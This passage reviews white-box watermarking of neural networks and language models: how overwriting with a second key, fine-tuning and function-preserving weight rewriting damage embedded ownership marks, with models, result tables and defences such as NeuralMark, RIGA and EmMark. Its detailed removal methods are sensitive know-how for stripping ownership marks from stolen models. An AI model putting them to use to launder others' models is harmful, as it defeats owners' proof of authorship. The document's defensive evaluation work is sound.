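Each row of a random key has a squared length of about M. To raise one new projection by s', training has to shift the averaged weights by s'/M times the corresponding new row. This changes an old projection by

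(s'/M) · (old row · new row)

Two random rows are nearly perpendicular. Their dot product is a sum of M random terms with mean 0 and variance 1, so its standard deviation is √M. The old projection therefore typically changes by s'/√M, where s' is the new margin. In a layer with M = 576, this is 4.2% of s', far too little to flip a bit.

However, each of the T' new bits adds a small change of this kind. The signs are random, so the changes partly cancel and the total grows with the square root of T'. The typical disturbance is s'·√(T'/M), and an old bit flips if the disturbance points the wrong way and exceeds s. The expected bit error rate is therefore

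Q( (s/s') · √(M/T') )

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. By this formula, a watermark is safer if it has a large margin and if the host layer has many averaged values for each new bit. The length of the owner's own message does not matter.

The disturbance s'·√(T'/M) is also the length of the shift in the averaged weights, because the entries of the old key are independent with variance 1. Any shift chosen independently of that key changes each old projection by a random amount whose standard deviation is the length of the shift, so retraining with a new key damages the old watermark no more than random noise of the same length would.

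### Why the first experiments lost more bits

With equal margins and 256 new bits, the formula predicts error rates of 6.7%, 1.7% and 0.13% for layers with M = 576, 1,152 and 2,304. In preliminary experiments, Uchida and colleagues observed 30.9%, 8.6% and 0.4%. The formula ranks the layers correctly, but the first two observed rates are about five times the predicted ones. The formula could match these rates only if the new margin were 3.0 times the old one in the smallest layer and 1.6 times in the middle layer, and nothing in the set-up explains such a difference.

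The simple model leaves out two effects that account for most of the gap. One is that the new rows also overlap with one another, so raising all the new projections to the same level takes a shift of length s'·√(T'/(M − T')). For 256 bits in the smallest layer, this is 0.89s' instead of 0.67s'.

The other effect is that embedding replaces part of the old weights. Before the attack, the old weights have some projection onto each new row, and training moves these projections to the values the new message requires. This erases whatever the old watermark stored in those directions. The new rows span T' of the M available dimensions, so each old projection loses a share r = T'/M of its margin on average. This share is 44% in the smallest layer.

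With both corrections, the old projections have

mean (1 − r)·s and variance s'²·r/(1 − r) + r(1 − r)·|w|²

where |w|² is the squared length of the old averaged weights, about s²·T/(M − T) if the watermark dominates them. The last term is there because the loss varies from bit to bit. The error rate is Q of the mean divided by the square root of the variance.

Nagai and colleagues later published a full set of overwriting results for the same three layers, each with a 256-bit watermark. The table sorts the results by r and compares them with both models, assuming equal margins.

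| r = T'/M | M | New bits T' | Simple model | Corrected model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 2,304 | 256 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.22 | 1,152 | 256 | 1.7% | 9% | 8.6% |
| 0.22 | 2,304 | 512 | 1.7% | 8% | 6.6% |
| 0.44 | 576 | 256 | 6.7% | 29% | 30.9% |
| 0.44 | 1,152 | 512 | 6.7% | 28% | 23.8% |
| 0.44 | 2,304 | 1,024 | 6.7% | 27% | 19.9% |
| 0.89 | 576 | 512 | 14% | 48% | 41.0% |
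| 0.89 | 1,152 | 1,024 | 14% | 48% | 42.9% |
| 0.89 | 2,304 | 2,048 | 14% | 48% | 35.5% |
| 1.78 | 576 | 1,024 | 23% | – | 51.1% |
| 1.78 | 1,152 | 2,048 | 23% | – | 50.7% |
| 3.56 | 576 | 2,048 | 30% | – | 52.7% |

Layers of different sizes have similar error rates at the same r, as both models predict. The corrected model comes close to the observed error rates up to r = 0.44, although it has no adjustable parameter. It overestimates the error rate for longer messages, probably because it assumes that all new projections end up at the same value. The regularizer acts strongly only on bits that are wrong or barely right, so training can leave much of the old signal in place. The corrected formula doesn't apply when T' exceeds M. Each observed figure comes from one run and 256 bits, so it has a sampling error of up to three percentage points.

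The embedding losses provide a separate check. After the attack with 256 bits on the smallest layer, the loss for the old key was 1.67. If the old projections follow a bell curve, this loss and the 30.9% error rate imply a mean of about 4.0, down by nearly half from the original margin of about 7.65, and a standard deviation of about 8.1. Starting from the original margin, the corrected model predicts a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 7.6, while the simple model predicts 7.65 and 5.1.

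The attack did not reduce accuracy. Overwriting the watermark in the middle layer gave a test error between 7.35% and 7.61%, compared with 7.98% for the marked network before the attack. Overwriting it in the largest layer gave a test error between 7.92% and 7.96%.

The watermark is still detectable at an error rate of 30.9%. The owner can read 177 of the 256 bits correctly, and a result this good would happen by chance about once in two billion readings. This is much weaker evidence than a chance probability of 2^−128, but it is still strong if the key was fixed in advance. At an error rate of 41%, the owner reads 151 bits correctly, which would happen by chance about once in 400 readings, so the evidence is weak.

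These data also cast doubt on the message lengths in *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*. It reports the same four error rates that Nagai and colleagues found in the smallest layer, but for new messages of M, 2M, 3M and 4M bits instead of 0.44M, 0.89M, 1.8M and 3.6M. Two independent experiments are unlikely to produce four error rates that match to three digits, so the shorter lengths are probably correct. An attacker would therefore need only about 1.8M bits, not 3M, to reduce the old watermark to chance.

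In the same table, DeepSigns has an error rate of zero at all four lengths. The team that made the comparison also developed DeepSigns. If the other column comes from an earlier experiment, the two schemes may not have been tested against the same attack, which would make the comparison weaker evidence for DeepSigns.

### Similar keys are not the cause

Wang and Kerschbaum explain overwriting differently in *RIGA*. They argue that a linear key has low capacity, so a randomly drawn key is likely to be "very similar" to the owner's key in some bit positions, where the new watermark then overwrites the old one.

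The interference model lets us test this explanation. The cosine between two random rows, a measure of their similarity, has a standard deviation of 1/√M, or 0.042 when M is 576. Two keys of 256 rows each form 65,536 pairs, and the most similar pair would typically have a cosine of about 0.18 in absolute value. Embedding the new bit from that pair moves the old projection by 0.18s', so even this pair could flip the old bit only if the new margin were more than five times the old one.

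The errors come from the combined effect of all the new rows, none of which resembles an old row. According to the model, the owner should therefore defend the watermark by increasing the old margin or the number of values that the key acts on. Making the key harder to guess would help if the errors came from similarity between new and old rows.

The resemblance explanation does hold when a scheme has no secret key, as with GreedyMark, which selects important weights by a public rule. A new message then occupies the same positions as the old one. Two random messages differ in about half of their bits, so the old message's error rate should be near 50% whatever the attacker's strength. The experiments by Yao and colleagues show this pattern.

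### Overwriting again and again

According to Goldblum's summary, *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* overwrites a watermark by drawing a new key and fine-tuning for several epochs, or passes through the data. *RIGA*, by Wang and Kerschbaum, uses a harsher version in which the attacker draws a new key and message every epoch. Each new key removes a further share r of the old signal and adds fresh noise. If the attacker embeds five successive 256-bit messages at the full margin in a layer with M = 2,304, the old signal shrinks to (1 − 0.11)^5, or 55%, and the corrected model predicts an error rate of about 22%, compared with 0.8% for a single key. One epoch may be too short to reach the full margin, in which case the damage would be smaller. An owner should still test repeated overwriting, because it works in layers that withstand a single new key of the same length.

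Wang and Kerschbaum compared three schemes on the digit classifier with 256-bit watermarks. The attacker knew everything, including the training data and the host layer, except the key that reads the message. The attack removed the watermark of Uchida and colleagues but not those of DeepSigns and RIGA. Wang and Kerschbaum also attacked RIGA on the face and text classifiers, with new messages of 256 or 512 bits. The embedding loss rose slightly and the bit error rate stayed at zero in every case.

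They suggest that DeepSigns and RIGA resist overwriting because their keys are too complex for a random key to resemble them. RIGA's key is a neural network, so it does at least differ from the key in the basic scheme. But DeepSigns multiplies its features by a random matrix, as Uchida and colleagues do, and differs only in using activations instead of weights, so the complexity of the matrix can't explain why DeepSigns survived.

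Wang and Kerschbaum also tried to remove watermarks by embedding a new one with a different scheme, and report that no combination of schemes removed the original. They give no error rates for the individual pairs, so it is unclear how close any of them came.

### Fine-tuning without a new key

Ordinary fine-tuning damages a watermark much less than overwriting does. It caused no errors in the 2017 experiments by Uchida and colleagues, and the embedding losses they reported show that the margins moved little. The losses fell from about 7.65 to about 7.05 when the pictures stayed the same, and from about 5.1 to 4.2 when the pictures changed.

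The lengths of the shifts explain the contrast. In the unmarked network, the averaged weights of the host layer had a length of about 2. Even if fine-tuning replaced these ordinary weights with those of an unrelated network and left the watermark's contribution unchanged, the shift would be only about 2.8 long. With a margin of 7.65, this would flip about 0.3% of the bits. Embedding 256 new bits at the same margin requires a shift of about 6.8 and also removes part of the old signal.

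Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate can do more damage to a watermark, but it also damages the model. Wang and Kerschbaum fine-tuned RIGA's digit classifier with initial learning rates from 0.01 to 0.05. At 0.01 and 0.02, the watermark's error rate never exceeded 15%. At 0.03 and above it did, but the classifier's accuracy also fell to about 10%, the same as random guessing among ten digits.

Yao and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 256-bit watermarks and a learning rate of 0.001. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, and did the reverse in a second experiment. Their comparison included Uchida and colleagues' basic scheme, GreedyMark, VoteMark (which adds noise during embedding and takes a majority vote when reading) and their own NeuralMark, which uses a secret subset of the weights.

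| Plain fine-tuning | Basic scheme | GreedyMark | VoteMark | NeuralMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, all weights | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, all weights | 2.7% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, host layer and classifier only | 14.1% | 5.9% | 14.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, host layer and classifier only | 29.7% | 17.6% | 28.1% | 0% |

Surprisingly, the basic watermark lost up to 30% of its bits in the last two rows, where only the host layer and the new output layer were trained and no second watermark was involved. With the rest of the network frozen, the host layer has to do most of the adapting, so its weights move further. The conference version of the paper calls the losses in these experiments "a slight reduction", which understates them, since 14.1% is already above the 11.3% that the paper's threshold allows.

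This attack lowers the model's accuracy. For the basic scheme, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.4%, compared with 93.3% after fine-tuning all weights. On CIFAR-100, it was 50.0% instead of 72.5%. A thief might accept the loss on CIFAR-10 but probably not the larger one on CIFAR-100.

### Stronger attacks on ResNet-18

The same team then ran the most detailed overwriting experiment available. They trained each network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100 while embedding the owner's watermark at a strength of 1, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs while embedding the attacker's watermark in the host layer. In one series, they raised the attacker's embedding strength from 1 to 1,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. In another, they kept the strength at 1 and raised the learning rate. Each table cell gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, then the bit error rate of the owner's watermark.

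| Strength, learning rate | Basic scheme | GreedyMark | VoteMark | NeuralMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.001 | 93.3% / 0% | 93.5% / 51.2% | 93.6% / 0% | 93.7% / 0% |
| 10, 0.001 | 93.6% / 0% | 93.3% / 48.8% | 93.1% / 0% | 93.4% / 0% |
| 50, 0.001 | 93.5% / 0% | 93.1% / 44.9% | 93.4% / 0% | 93.5% / 0% |
| 100, 0.001 | 93.0% / 5.5% | 93.2% / 45.7% | 93.5% / 3.5% | 93.5% / 0% |
| 1,000, 0.001 | 92.9% / 46.1% | 92.9% / 50.4% | 92.8% / 40.6% | 93.1% / 0% |
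| 1, 0.005 | 92.2% / 27.0% | 92.1% / 50.0% | 92.5% / 21.1% | 91.8% / 0.4% |
| 1, 0.01 | 91.8% / 37.9% | 91.5% / 50.4% | 91.8% / 39.9% | 91.6% / 7.8% |
| 1, 0.1 | 79.7% / 52.7% | 72.4% / 46.9% | 70.9% / 45.7% | 75.2% / 49.2% |
| 1, 1 | 10.0% / 46.5% | 10.0% / 52.0% | 10.0% / 46.5% | 10.0% / 55.5% |

The attacker's message was readable without errors in every run. In runs where the owner's bits also survived, the network carried two watermarks, and a judge would have to decide between two ownership claims.

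An attacker can erase the basic watermark by retraining with a new key at 1,000 times the owner's strength. The owner's watermark then falls to chance, while accuracy is 92.9%, only 0.3 percentage points below that of an unmarked network after ordinary fine-tuning. The watermark is still tougher than its reputation suggests. It lost no bits at 50 times the owner's strength, and at 100 times its error rate was still within the 11.3% limit. A test at the owner's own strength would therefore have made the watermark seem more secure than it is.

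GreedyMark shows the opposite pattern. It survived ordinary fine-tuning of all weights almost perfectly, but even the weakest second watermark reduced detection to chance. A high score for robustness to fine-tuning therefore does not indicate whether a watermark will survive overwriting.

The interference model explains why the regularization strength λ matters so little at first. When a new projection is already a distance p on its correct side, the regularizer pushes it with a force of about λ·e^(−p). If an attacker multiplies λ by 100, the force falls to the same value once the projection has moved only ln 100, or about 4.6, further out. The new margin therefore grows slowly with λ, and the old bits survive.

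At a strength of 1,000, large training steps probably cause the sudden collapse. In the basic scheme, one step moves a new projection that starts near zero by about λμM/(2L), where μ is the learning rate and L the number of filters. If the layer has 3 × 3 filters and as many filters as input channels, M/L is 9 and the first step moves the projection by 4.5. With a momentum of 0.9, as in the original training, that step eventually carries it about ten times as far. The regularizer doesn't pull an oversized projection back, so the new margin could end up several times larger than the old one. At a strength of 100, the projection would move a tenth as far. Yao and colleagues don't report the margins, so this is a guess, but an owner who repeats the test can check it by printing the new projections.

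The learning-rate series is harder to interpret, because a higher learning rate also makes ordinary fine-tuning more destructive. At a learning rate of 0.01, Yao and colleagues measured a NeuralMark error rate of 3.1% after plain fine-tuning and 7.8% after overwriting, so roughly 40% of the errors were unrelated to the new key. They give no plain fine-tuning result for the basic scheme, so it is unclear how much of its 37.9% error rate came from the second watermark. At a learning rate of 0.1, every watermark was lost, but accuracy also fell by 14 to 23 percentage points, which makes the attack useless.

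In the other direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the preprint version of the paper gives error rates for VoteMark of 1.6%, 2.0%, 2.7%, 6.3% and 43.4% as the attacker's strength rises from 1 to 1,000. Fine-tuning alone had given VoteMark an error rate of 2.0%, so the new key had no measurable effect up to a strength of 50, and the few errors came from the change of task. NeuralMark again lost no bits at any strength. Higher learning rates of 0.005 and 0.01 raised NeuralMark's error rate to 0.4% and 3.5%, and VoteMark's to 28.9% and 37.9%.

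Yao and colleagues also varied the number of filtering rounds that NeuralMark uses to select its weights. At a learning rate of 0.01, the error rates on CIFAR-10 were 7.8% with four rounds, 5.1% with six and 10.2% with eight. They conclude that six rounds are best. But these rates amount to 20, 13 and 26 wrong bits in one run each, and the difference between four and six rounds could easily be due to chance. With eight rounds, the watermark had only three more matching bits than the 227 required for a limit of 2^−128.

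Some owners may prefer to make overwriting damage the network instead of making it harmless. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) adds a term to the training loss so that the network works normally when its marked weights are intact and badly when someone changes them. Training simulates the attack by adding random noise to those weights, and the paper reports that overwriting significantly reduces accuracy.

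Noise is a fair substitute for an overwriting run when measuring the effect on the old bits, because the interference model depends mainly on the length of the shift. It is less suitable for measuring the effect on accuracy, because a real attacker trains on the task at the same time and can repair the damage, as the stable accuracies in the ResNet-18 table show. An owner who relies on such a defence should test it against a full overwriting run with task training, not against noise alone.

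### Layers with millions of weights

Yao and colleagues also embedded watermarks in two GPT-2 language models and three image transformers, but they tested overwriting only on ResNet-18. Estimates for large transformers have to come from the interference model rather than from experiments.

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. If it carries a 256-bit watermark whose key acts on every weight, M is 16.8 million, and √(M/T') is 256 for a second watermark of the same length. At equal margins, the new key changes each old projection by 0.4% of its margin, and no bits flip. To push the error rate above 11.3%, the attacker would need a margin about 210 times the owner's. Alternatively, the attacker could embed a message of about 4.5 million bits, but its key would take up about 300 terabytes in 32-bit precision.

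The protection disappears if the owner averages the matrix over one of its dimensions, as Uchida and colleagues do with filters. M is then only 4,096, and the corrected model predicts an error rate of 10% for 1,024 new bits and 31% for 2,048. Averaging protects against reordering but removes almost all of a large layer's capacity.

However, a large M does not protect against ordinary retraining. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the matrix has a length of about 41, so the projections of an unmarked layer have a standard deviation of 41. Suppose the owner stops training when every bit has a margin of 10. Any change to the layer with a length of 8.2, a fifth of the matrix's length, would flip about 11% of the bits. Reaching the attacker's margin of 210 times the owner's requires a change of about the same length, so retraining with a new key has no advantage over long fine-tuning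 on another task.

The owner can check this without an attack by fine-tuning the model for a typical downstream use, subtracting the old weights from the new ones in the host layer, and calculating the length of the difference. The margin should be at least three times that length, which keeps the expected error rate near 0.1%. A model that customers will retrain heavily needs a larger margin.

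## Schemes built to survive a second embedding

A wide margin helps the old bits survive under any scheme. Some designs also try to keep the attacker's changes away from the values the owner will read. They hide which weights carry the watermark, read it with a more complex key, mark activations instead of weights, or spread each bit over several layers.

### Hiding which weights carry the watermark

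NeuralMark, the scheme by Yao and colleagues, derives the message from the key and then uses the message to choose the weights:

1. The owner draws a random key matrix and puts it through SHAKE-256, a cryptographic hash function. The output is the watermark, normally 256 bits.
2. The owner lists the host layer's weights in a row and repeats the watermark underneath until every weight has a bit.
3. Weights above a 1 stay and weights above a 0 drop out. The owner repeats this filtering on the remaining weights, four times in the standard setting.
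4. The owner averages the remaining weights in groups and embeds the watermark in these averages, using the same key matrix and the usual embedding regularizer.

Even a slight change to the key gives an unrelated watermark, so an attacker with a different key selects different weights. The paper illustrates this with 16 weights, where the owner's watermark is 1010 and the attacker's is 0110.

| | Owner keeps | Attacker keeps | In common |
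|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | all 16 | all 16 | 16 |
| After one round | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | 3, 7, 11, 15 |
| After two rounds | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 6, 11, 14 | none |

The outcome in this example is a little lucky. If the two parties choose independently, the attacker keeps any given weight with probability 1/2^R after R rounds, so after two rounds the attacker should share one of the owner's four weights on average. After four rounds, the expected overlap is about 6%. Yao and colleagues measured the overlap for five forged watermarks and found that it fell towards zero as they added rounds.

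The damage from the attack is proportional to the overlap between the attacker's weights and the owner's. Filtering preserves the order of the weights, so if the groups consist of consecutive weights, an owner's average and the corresponding attacker's average come from roughly the same stretch of the layer. When the attacker shifts all the weights in one average, only one in 16 of the weights in the owner's average shifts too, so that average moves about a sixteenth as far. The attacker would need a margin 16 times as large to do the same damage as in an unfiltered layer. This fits the ResNet-18 results, in which NeuralMark lost no bits to an attacker with 1,000 times the owner's embedding strength.

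Every round also halves the number of weights that carry the watermark:

| Rounds | Expected overlap | Weights left from 36,864 | Weights left from 2,359,296 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25% | 2,304 | 147,456 |
| 6 | 1.56% | 576 | 36,864 |
| 8 | 0.39% | 144 | 9,216 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 36 | 2,304 |

The smaller layer is the host layer from the 2017 experiments, and the larger one is the same size as the largest layers in ResNet-18. Eight rounds in the smaller layer leave only 144 values for 256 bits, so the bits are fragile even if they fit.

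Fewer remaining weights also mean smaller groups to average, and NeuralMark relies on this averaging to withstand ordinary retraining. Averaging g weights reduces the effect of independent changes by a factor of √g. Yao and colleagues tested NeuralMark with and without averaging. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, the bit error rate was 3.1% with averaging and 18.4% without it. After they set a random 60% of the host layer's weights to zero, the rates were 0.8% and 21.5%. Both rates without averaging exceed the 11.3% limit for a 256-bit message.

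The scheme resists a second watermark because the selection of weights is secret, not because it uses a hash. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a secret selection unrelated to the message would also resist overwriting, and they use the hash to make forging a key harder. The secrecy ends when the owner reveals the key to prove ownership, and anyone who learns the key then knows exactly which weights to change.

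An attacker could also ignore the filter and shift every weight in the layer. Hiding the watermark's location doesn't help then, and the watermark's survival depends on its margin and the averaging, as it does under fine-tuning. The overlap argument applies only to attackers who filter with a watermark of their own.

Yao and colleagues give the attacker a generous budget of 100 passes through the data, half the 200 they used to train the original network. One pass took about 25 seconds in their timing test, so the attack takes about 42 minutes and the original training about 84. Few thieves could spend half the training cost of a large language model on removing a watermark. The test is also limited because the attacker embeds only one new watermark. By the estimate above, the disturbances from successive keys would add up like random steps, so it would take about 256 keys at full margin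 to do the damage of a single key in an unfiltered layer.

### Reading the message with a trained network

In *RIGA*, Wang and Kerschbaum replace the key matrix with an extractor, a network with three fully connected layers. It takes the host layer's weights (or their filter averages) as input and outputs the message. The owner trains the extractor and the marked network in alternation. The extractor learns to output the owner's message for the marked weights and a random message for each of 500 unmarked networks. Without those unmarked examples, it could ignore its input and always output the owner's message.

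The conjecture about why RIGA survives a second embedding relies on the resemblance between keys, but that resemblance does not cause the errors in the basic scheme either, so the extractor's advantage probably has another cause.

One possible reason the watermark survives a second embedding is how the extractor is trained. The training data are one set of marked weights and 500 sets from independently trained networks, which differ from the marked weights far more than a retrained copy does. Nothing in this training pushes the extractor to give a different output for weights close to the marked ones, so it may return the owner's message for a wide range of similar weights, including copies that carry a second watermark.

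The pruning experiments are consistent with this. Wang and Kerschbaum deleted more than 95% of the weights, starting with the largest, and the bit error rate stayed negligible for the digit and face classifiers. They conclude that the watermark does not depend on any particular subset of the weights. But the extractor may also depend very little on its inputs, since it still outputs the message when nearly all of them are zero. An owner can check this by applying the extractor to an all-zero layer, to heavily pruned unmarked networks and to networks trained on other data. If the message appears there too, finding it in a suspect network is not evidence of copying.

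The possibility matters because the binomial formula for chance matches does not apply to RIGA. The formula assumes that the key is independent of the message, but RIGA's key is an extractor trained to fit the message. RIGA can also store a colour logo of 128 × 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers, and much of that picture must be in the extractor. The length of the message therefore does not measure the evidence in the weights.

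Wang and Kerschbaum tested for false matches with two networks that carried the same logo and had identical training settings. One owner's extractor recovered only a badly blurred logo from the other owner's network. The result is reassuring, but it covers only one pair. They leave the threshold for a match to future work. An owner would have to estimate the false-alarm rate from unmarked networks that the extractor has never seen, and even zero false matches in 200 such networks would show only that the rate is probably below 1.5%.

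The overwriting test may also have been too easy. If the attacker also uses RIGA, the attacker's extractor can learn to read a new message from nearly unchanged weights, so the first watermark survives. Embedding with a fixed random key is a better test because it forces the weights to change. RIGA's watermark did survive embedding with other schemes, but an owner should repeat that attack at high embedding strength and record the error rates.

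### Marking activations, or many layers at once

In DeepSigns, a 2019 scheme by Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, the owner averages the activations that the secret inputs produce in one layer and multiplies the averages by the random key matrix. Wang and Kerschbaum explain that embedding the watermark adds two terms to the loss, one that groups the activations into the bell-shaped clusters the scheme assumes and one that writes the message.

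The attacker does not know the secret inputs, so a new watermark is likely to use different ones. The task itself may protect the watermark more than this secrecy does. Later layers compute the network's answer from the activations, so an attacker cannot change the activations freely without losing accuracy. The weights of a large layer, however, can change in many directions without affecting the answer. This would explain why DeepSigns survived attacks that removed the basic watermark, even though both use a random matrix.

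If this explanation is correct, DeepSigns should be weaker when the thief retrains the network for a different task, because the activations then have to change. It should also be weaker when the attacker's inputs resemble the owner's, because shifting the average activation for one set would also shift it for the other. An evaluator should test both cases.

According to Yao and colleagues, a 2020 scheme by Feng and Zhang uses the secret key to pick weights and spreads the message across several layers. They credit it with resisting overwriting but not forging. If a bit is spread evenly across ten layers, an attacker who wipes out one layer's contribution removes only a tenth of the bit's margin. The attacker has to disturb most of the layers, which takes more computation and risks more damage to the model's accuracy.

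Marking many layers seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.9% with NeuralMark in every layer and between 76.3% and 76.7% with NeuralMark in a single layer. These figures come from single runs, so part of the difference may be chance.

### Rewriting the network without a new key

A watermark that survives a second embedding can still be removed without one. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, so an attacker can replace a network's weights with an equivalent set that no longer yields the watermark's message.

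Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *And Then There Were None*, used this freedom against nine white-box schemes, including the basic scheme, DeepSigns, RIGA and GreedyMark. The attack made the messages almost random without changing the networks' behavior. It required no training data and no knowledge of the scheme, or even of whether the network carried a watermark. It succeeded because the schemes rely on the order, size and sign of particular weights or activations, which can all differ between equivalent networks.

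Their summary of earlier research lists eight of the nine schemes as safe from overwriting, all except the basic one. One of the eight, GreedyMark, later lost its message to the weakest second watermark in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, which shows how much such a label depends on the tests behind it.

NeuralMark's tests cover forging, overwriting, fine-tuning and pruning, but not rewriting the weights in a way that preserves the network's function. Its filter selects weights by their position in the list, so if the order changes, the owner reads the wrong weights. The basic scheme, by contrast, still works when the host layer's own filters are reordered.

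An owner who has kept the original network can try to undo the rewriting by matching each neuron in the suspect copy to its closest counterpart in the original before reading the message. The owner can also compare the two networks' outputs, which doesn't depend on the watermark. A network that has only been rewritten gives the same outputs as the original on every input, apart from rounding, and an independently trained network would not. Further training destroys this exact agreement.

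### What tests on language models show

Yao and colleagues embedded NeuralMark in the small and medium versions of the language model GPT-2 using low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. They trained the models to turn structured data into sentences, with five passes through the training data, and used ten filtering rounds instead of four. All watermark bits were readable. The BLEU score, which measures text quality by overlap with reference sentences, went from 69.36 to 69.59 in the small model and from 68.70 to 67.73 in the medium one.

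This shows that the watermark can be embedded in a language model, but the team did not attack these two models. Ten rounds should reduce the overlap with an attacker's weights to about 0.1%, but they would also leave only about 1,700 of the 1.8 million weights in a matrix the size of GPT-2 small's main attention matrix. With so few weights to average, the watermark's resistance to further fine-tuning is more doubtful than its resistance to overwriting. The ResNet-18 results used four rounds, so they are not enough to tell whether a ten-round watermark would survive fine-tuning.

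Zhang and Koushanfar (2024) tested a second watermark on a larger language model in *EmMark*. Their scheme marks quantised models, which store each weight as one of a few levels, such as 16 for 4-bit weights. The owner scores the weights by how well they tolerate a change and how important their channel is to the model. A secret random seed then picks which of the best candidates carry the message. The owner moves each chosen weight up one level for a +1 and down one level for a −1, and reads the message by subtracting the original weights.

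The test used OPT-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion weights, with 40 watermark bits in each of its 192 quantised layers. The attacker knew the method but not the seed or the full-precision model used to compute the scores, and changed between 100 and 300 weights per layer. At 300 changes per layer, average accuracy on four language tasks fell from about 61% to below 20%, but the owner could still read over 95% of the bits.

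Much of this resistance comes from chance. The owner picks 40 weights from 2,000 candidates per layer, so an attacker who knew all the candidates and changed 300 of them would hit only 15% of the marked weights. The watermark's total length helps even more. If each of the 7,680 bits has a 50% chance of matching by accident, as Zhang and Koushanfar assume, the owner can lose about 42% of them and still meet the 2^−128 standard. With a 256-bit message, the owner can lose only 11.3%.

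The result depends on the claim that 300 changes per layer ruin the model, which may not hold elsewhere. In a separate test, 40 changes at random positions in each layer of the 4-bit OPT-2.7B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 14.61 to 27.88. The same changes raised it by at most 0.02 in three LLaMA-2 models. A possible cause is that changing a weight already at the highest level turns it into the lowest one, which EmMark avoids by excluding such weights. An attacker could exclude them too, and might then change far more weights without ruining the model.

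Zhang and Koushanfar did not test fine-tuning, because common methods for quantised models add new matrices and leave the stored weights unchanged. A thief could convert the model to higher precision, retrain it and quantise it again, which would probably shift many weights by one quantisation level. Reading the watermark also requires the owner's private copy of the original weights, so a judge has to trust that copy.

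*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark designed to survive equivalent rewriting. The scheme calculates a quantity from the attention layers that such rewriting should leave unchanged. It then adjusts a few values in the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, to satisfy linear equations involving this quantity. To check for the watermark, the owner first restores the order of the rows by comparing them with the original model. The watermark counts as present if the secret key fits much better than random keys in at least 30 of 50 marked rows.

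They tested Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B against fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation and the averaging of several users' copies. They didn't test a second watermark, but argue that an attacker who doesn't know which rows are marked has to choose rows at random. Llama3-8B has about 128,000 rows, so a second set of 50 random rows has only a 2% chance of including at least one of the owner's. But the attacker can mark more than 50 rows. The watermark is also weaker evidence of ownership than NeuralMark's. With the settings they used, a wrong key passes the test about seven times in ten billion, or roughly 2^−30.

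Like DeepSigns, the method in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks a model's internal activations. It uses directions that matter to the model's predictions but change little under compression. In five models with seven to eight billion weights, the bit error rate ranged from 0% to 12.5% after low-rank fine-tuning, pruning or quantisation, and reached 37.5% after distillation. The paper's table of attacks does not include embedding a second watermark.

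These error rates are less informative than they look. They are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests a message of only eight bits, and an unmarked model would match all eight by chance about once in 256 readings. An error rate of 37.5% means that five bits match, and an unmarked model would match at least five 36% of the time. Ding and colleagues therefore also use a continuous score, which ranged from 3.75 to 6.09 in marked models and from −0.22 to 1.37 in unmarked ones. After low-rank fine-tuning, the score of DeepSeek's model fell from 3.75 to 0.66, inside the unmarked range, although all its bits were still correct. The guarantee also excludes attackers who reorganise the model's internal representations, so it doesn't cover equivalent rewriting.

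A watermark can also be hidden in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) restricts the watermark to a few secret experts and detects it in ordinary generated text. It reports that the watermark carries over to models distilled from the marked one, which weight watermarks cannot do. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* leaves the experts unchanged and adjusts the attention layers before them, so that a secret trigger sends the text to experts the owner chose. The owner identifies the licensee by which experts are activated. The scheme assumes that a thief lacks the resources to train an equivalent model or distil the stolen one on a large scale.

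Some language-model watermarks may coexist with a second one by design. *GaussMark* (2025) adds a small random perturbation to the weights and tests the generated text for its statistical trace. A second, independent perturbation would add to the first without cancelling it, so in principle both should be detectable.

*EmbTracker* (2026) tested a second embedding on a black-box watermark for language models that several parties train together. One party embedded its own watermark using the owner's method. The original watermark could still be verified at a very high rate, and the new one was also readable.

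## Deciding ownership when a model carries two watermarks

If a thief embeds a second watermark without destroying the first, the network contains both, as in many of the ResNet-18 runs by Yao and colleagues. Each party can then give a judge a key that extracts a perfect message. Kuribayashi and colleagues point out that a third party can hardly tell which watermark is the original. According to *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020), the owner can then no longer prove sole ownership.

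### The copy with a single watermark

Yao and colleagues propose to settle the dispute by checking which party can produce a copy with only its own watermark. The owner has a copy from before the theft, which contains only the owner's watermark. The thief started from the marked model, so all of the thief's copies contain the owner's watermark too. The thief could train a new model with only the thief's watermark, but would then have had no need to steal one. *SSL-WM* (2022), which proposes a black-box watermark for pretrained encoders, includes an earlier version of this argument.

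Guo and colleagues consider a thief who lacks an unmarked original and forges one. The thief picks a key and calculates backwards from the stolen weights to what they might have been before a watermark was embedded with that key. The owner's watermark should still be readable in the forgery, which would expose the thief, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

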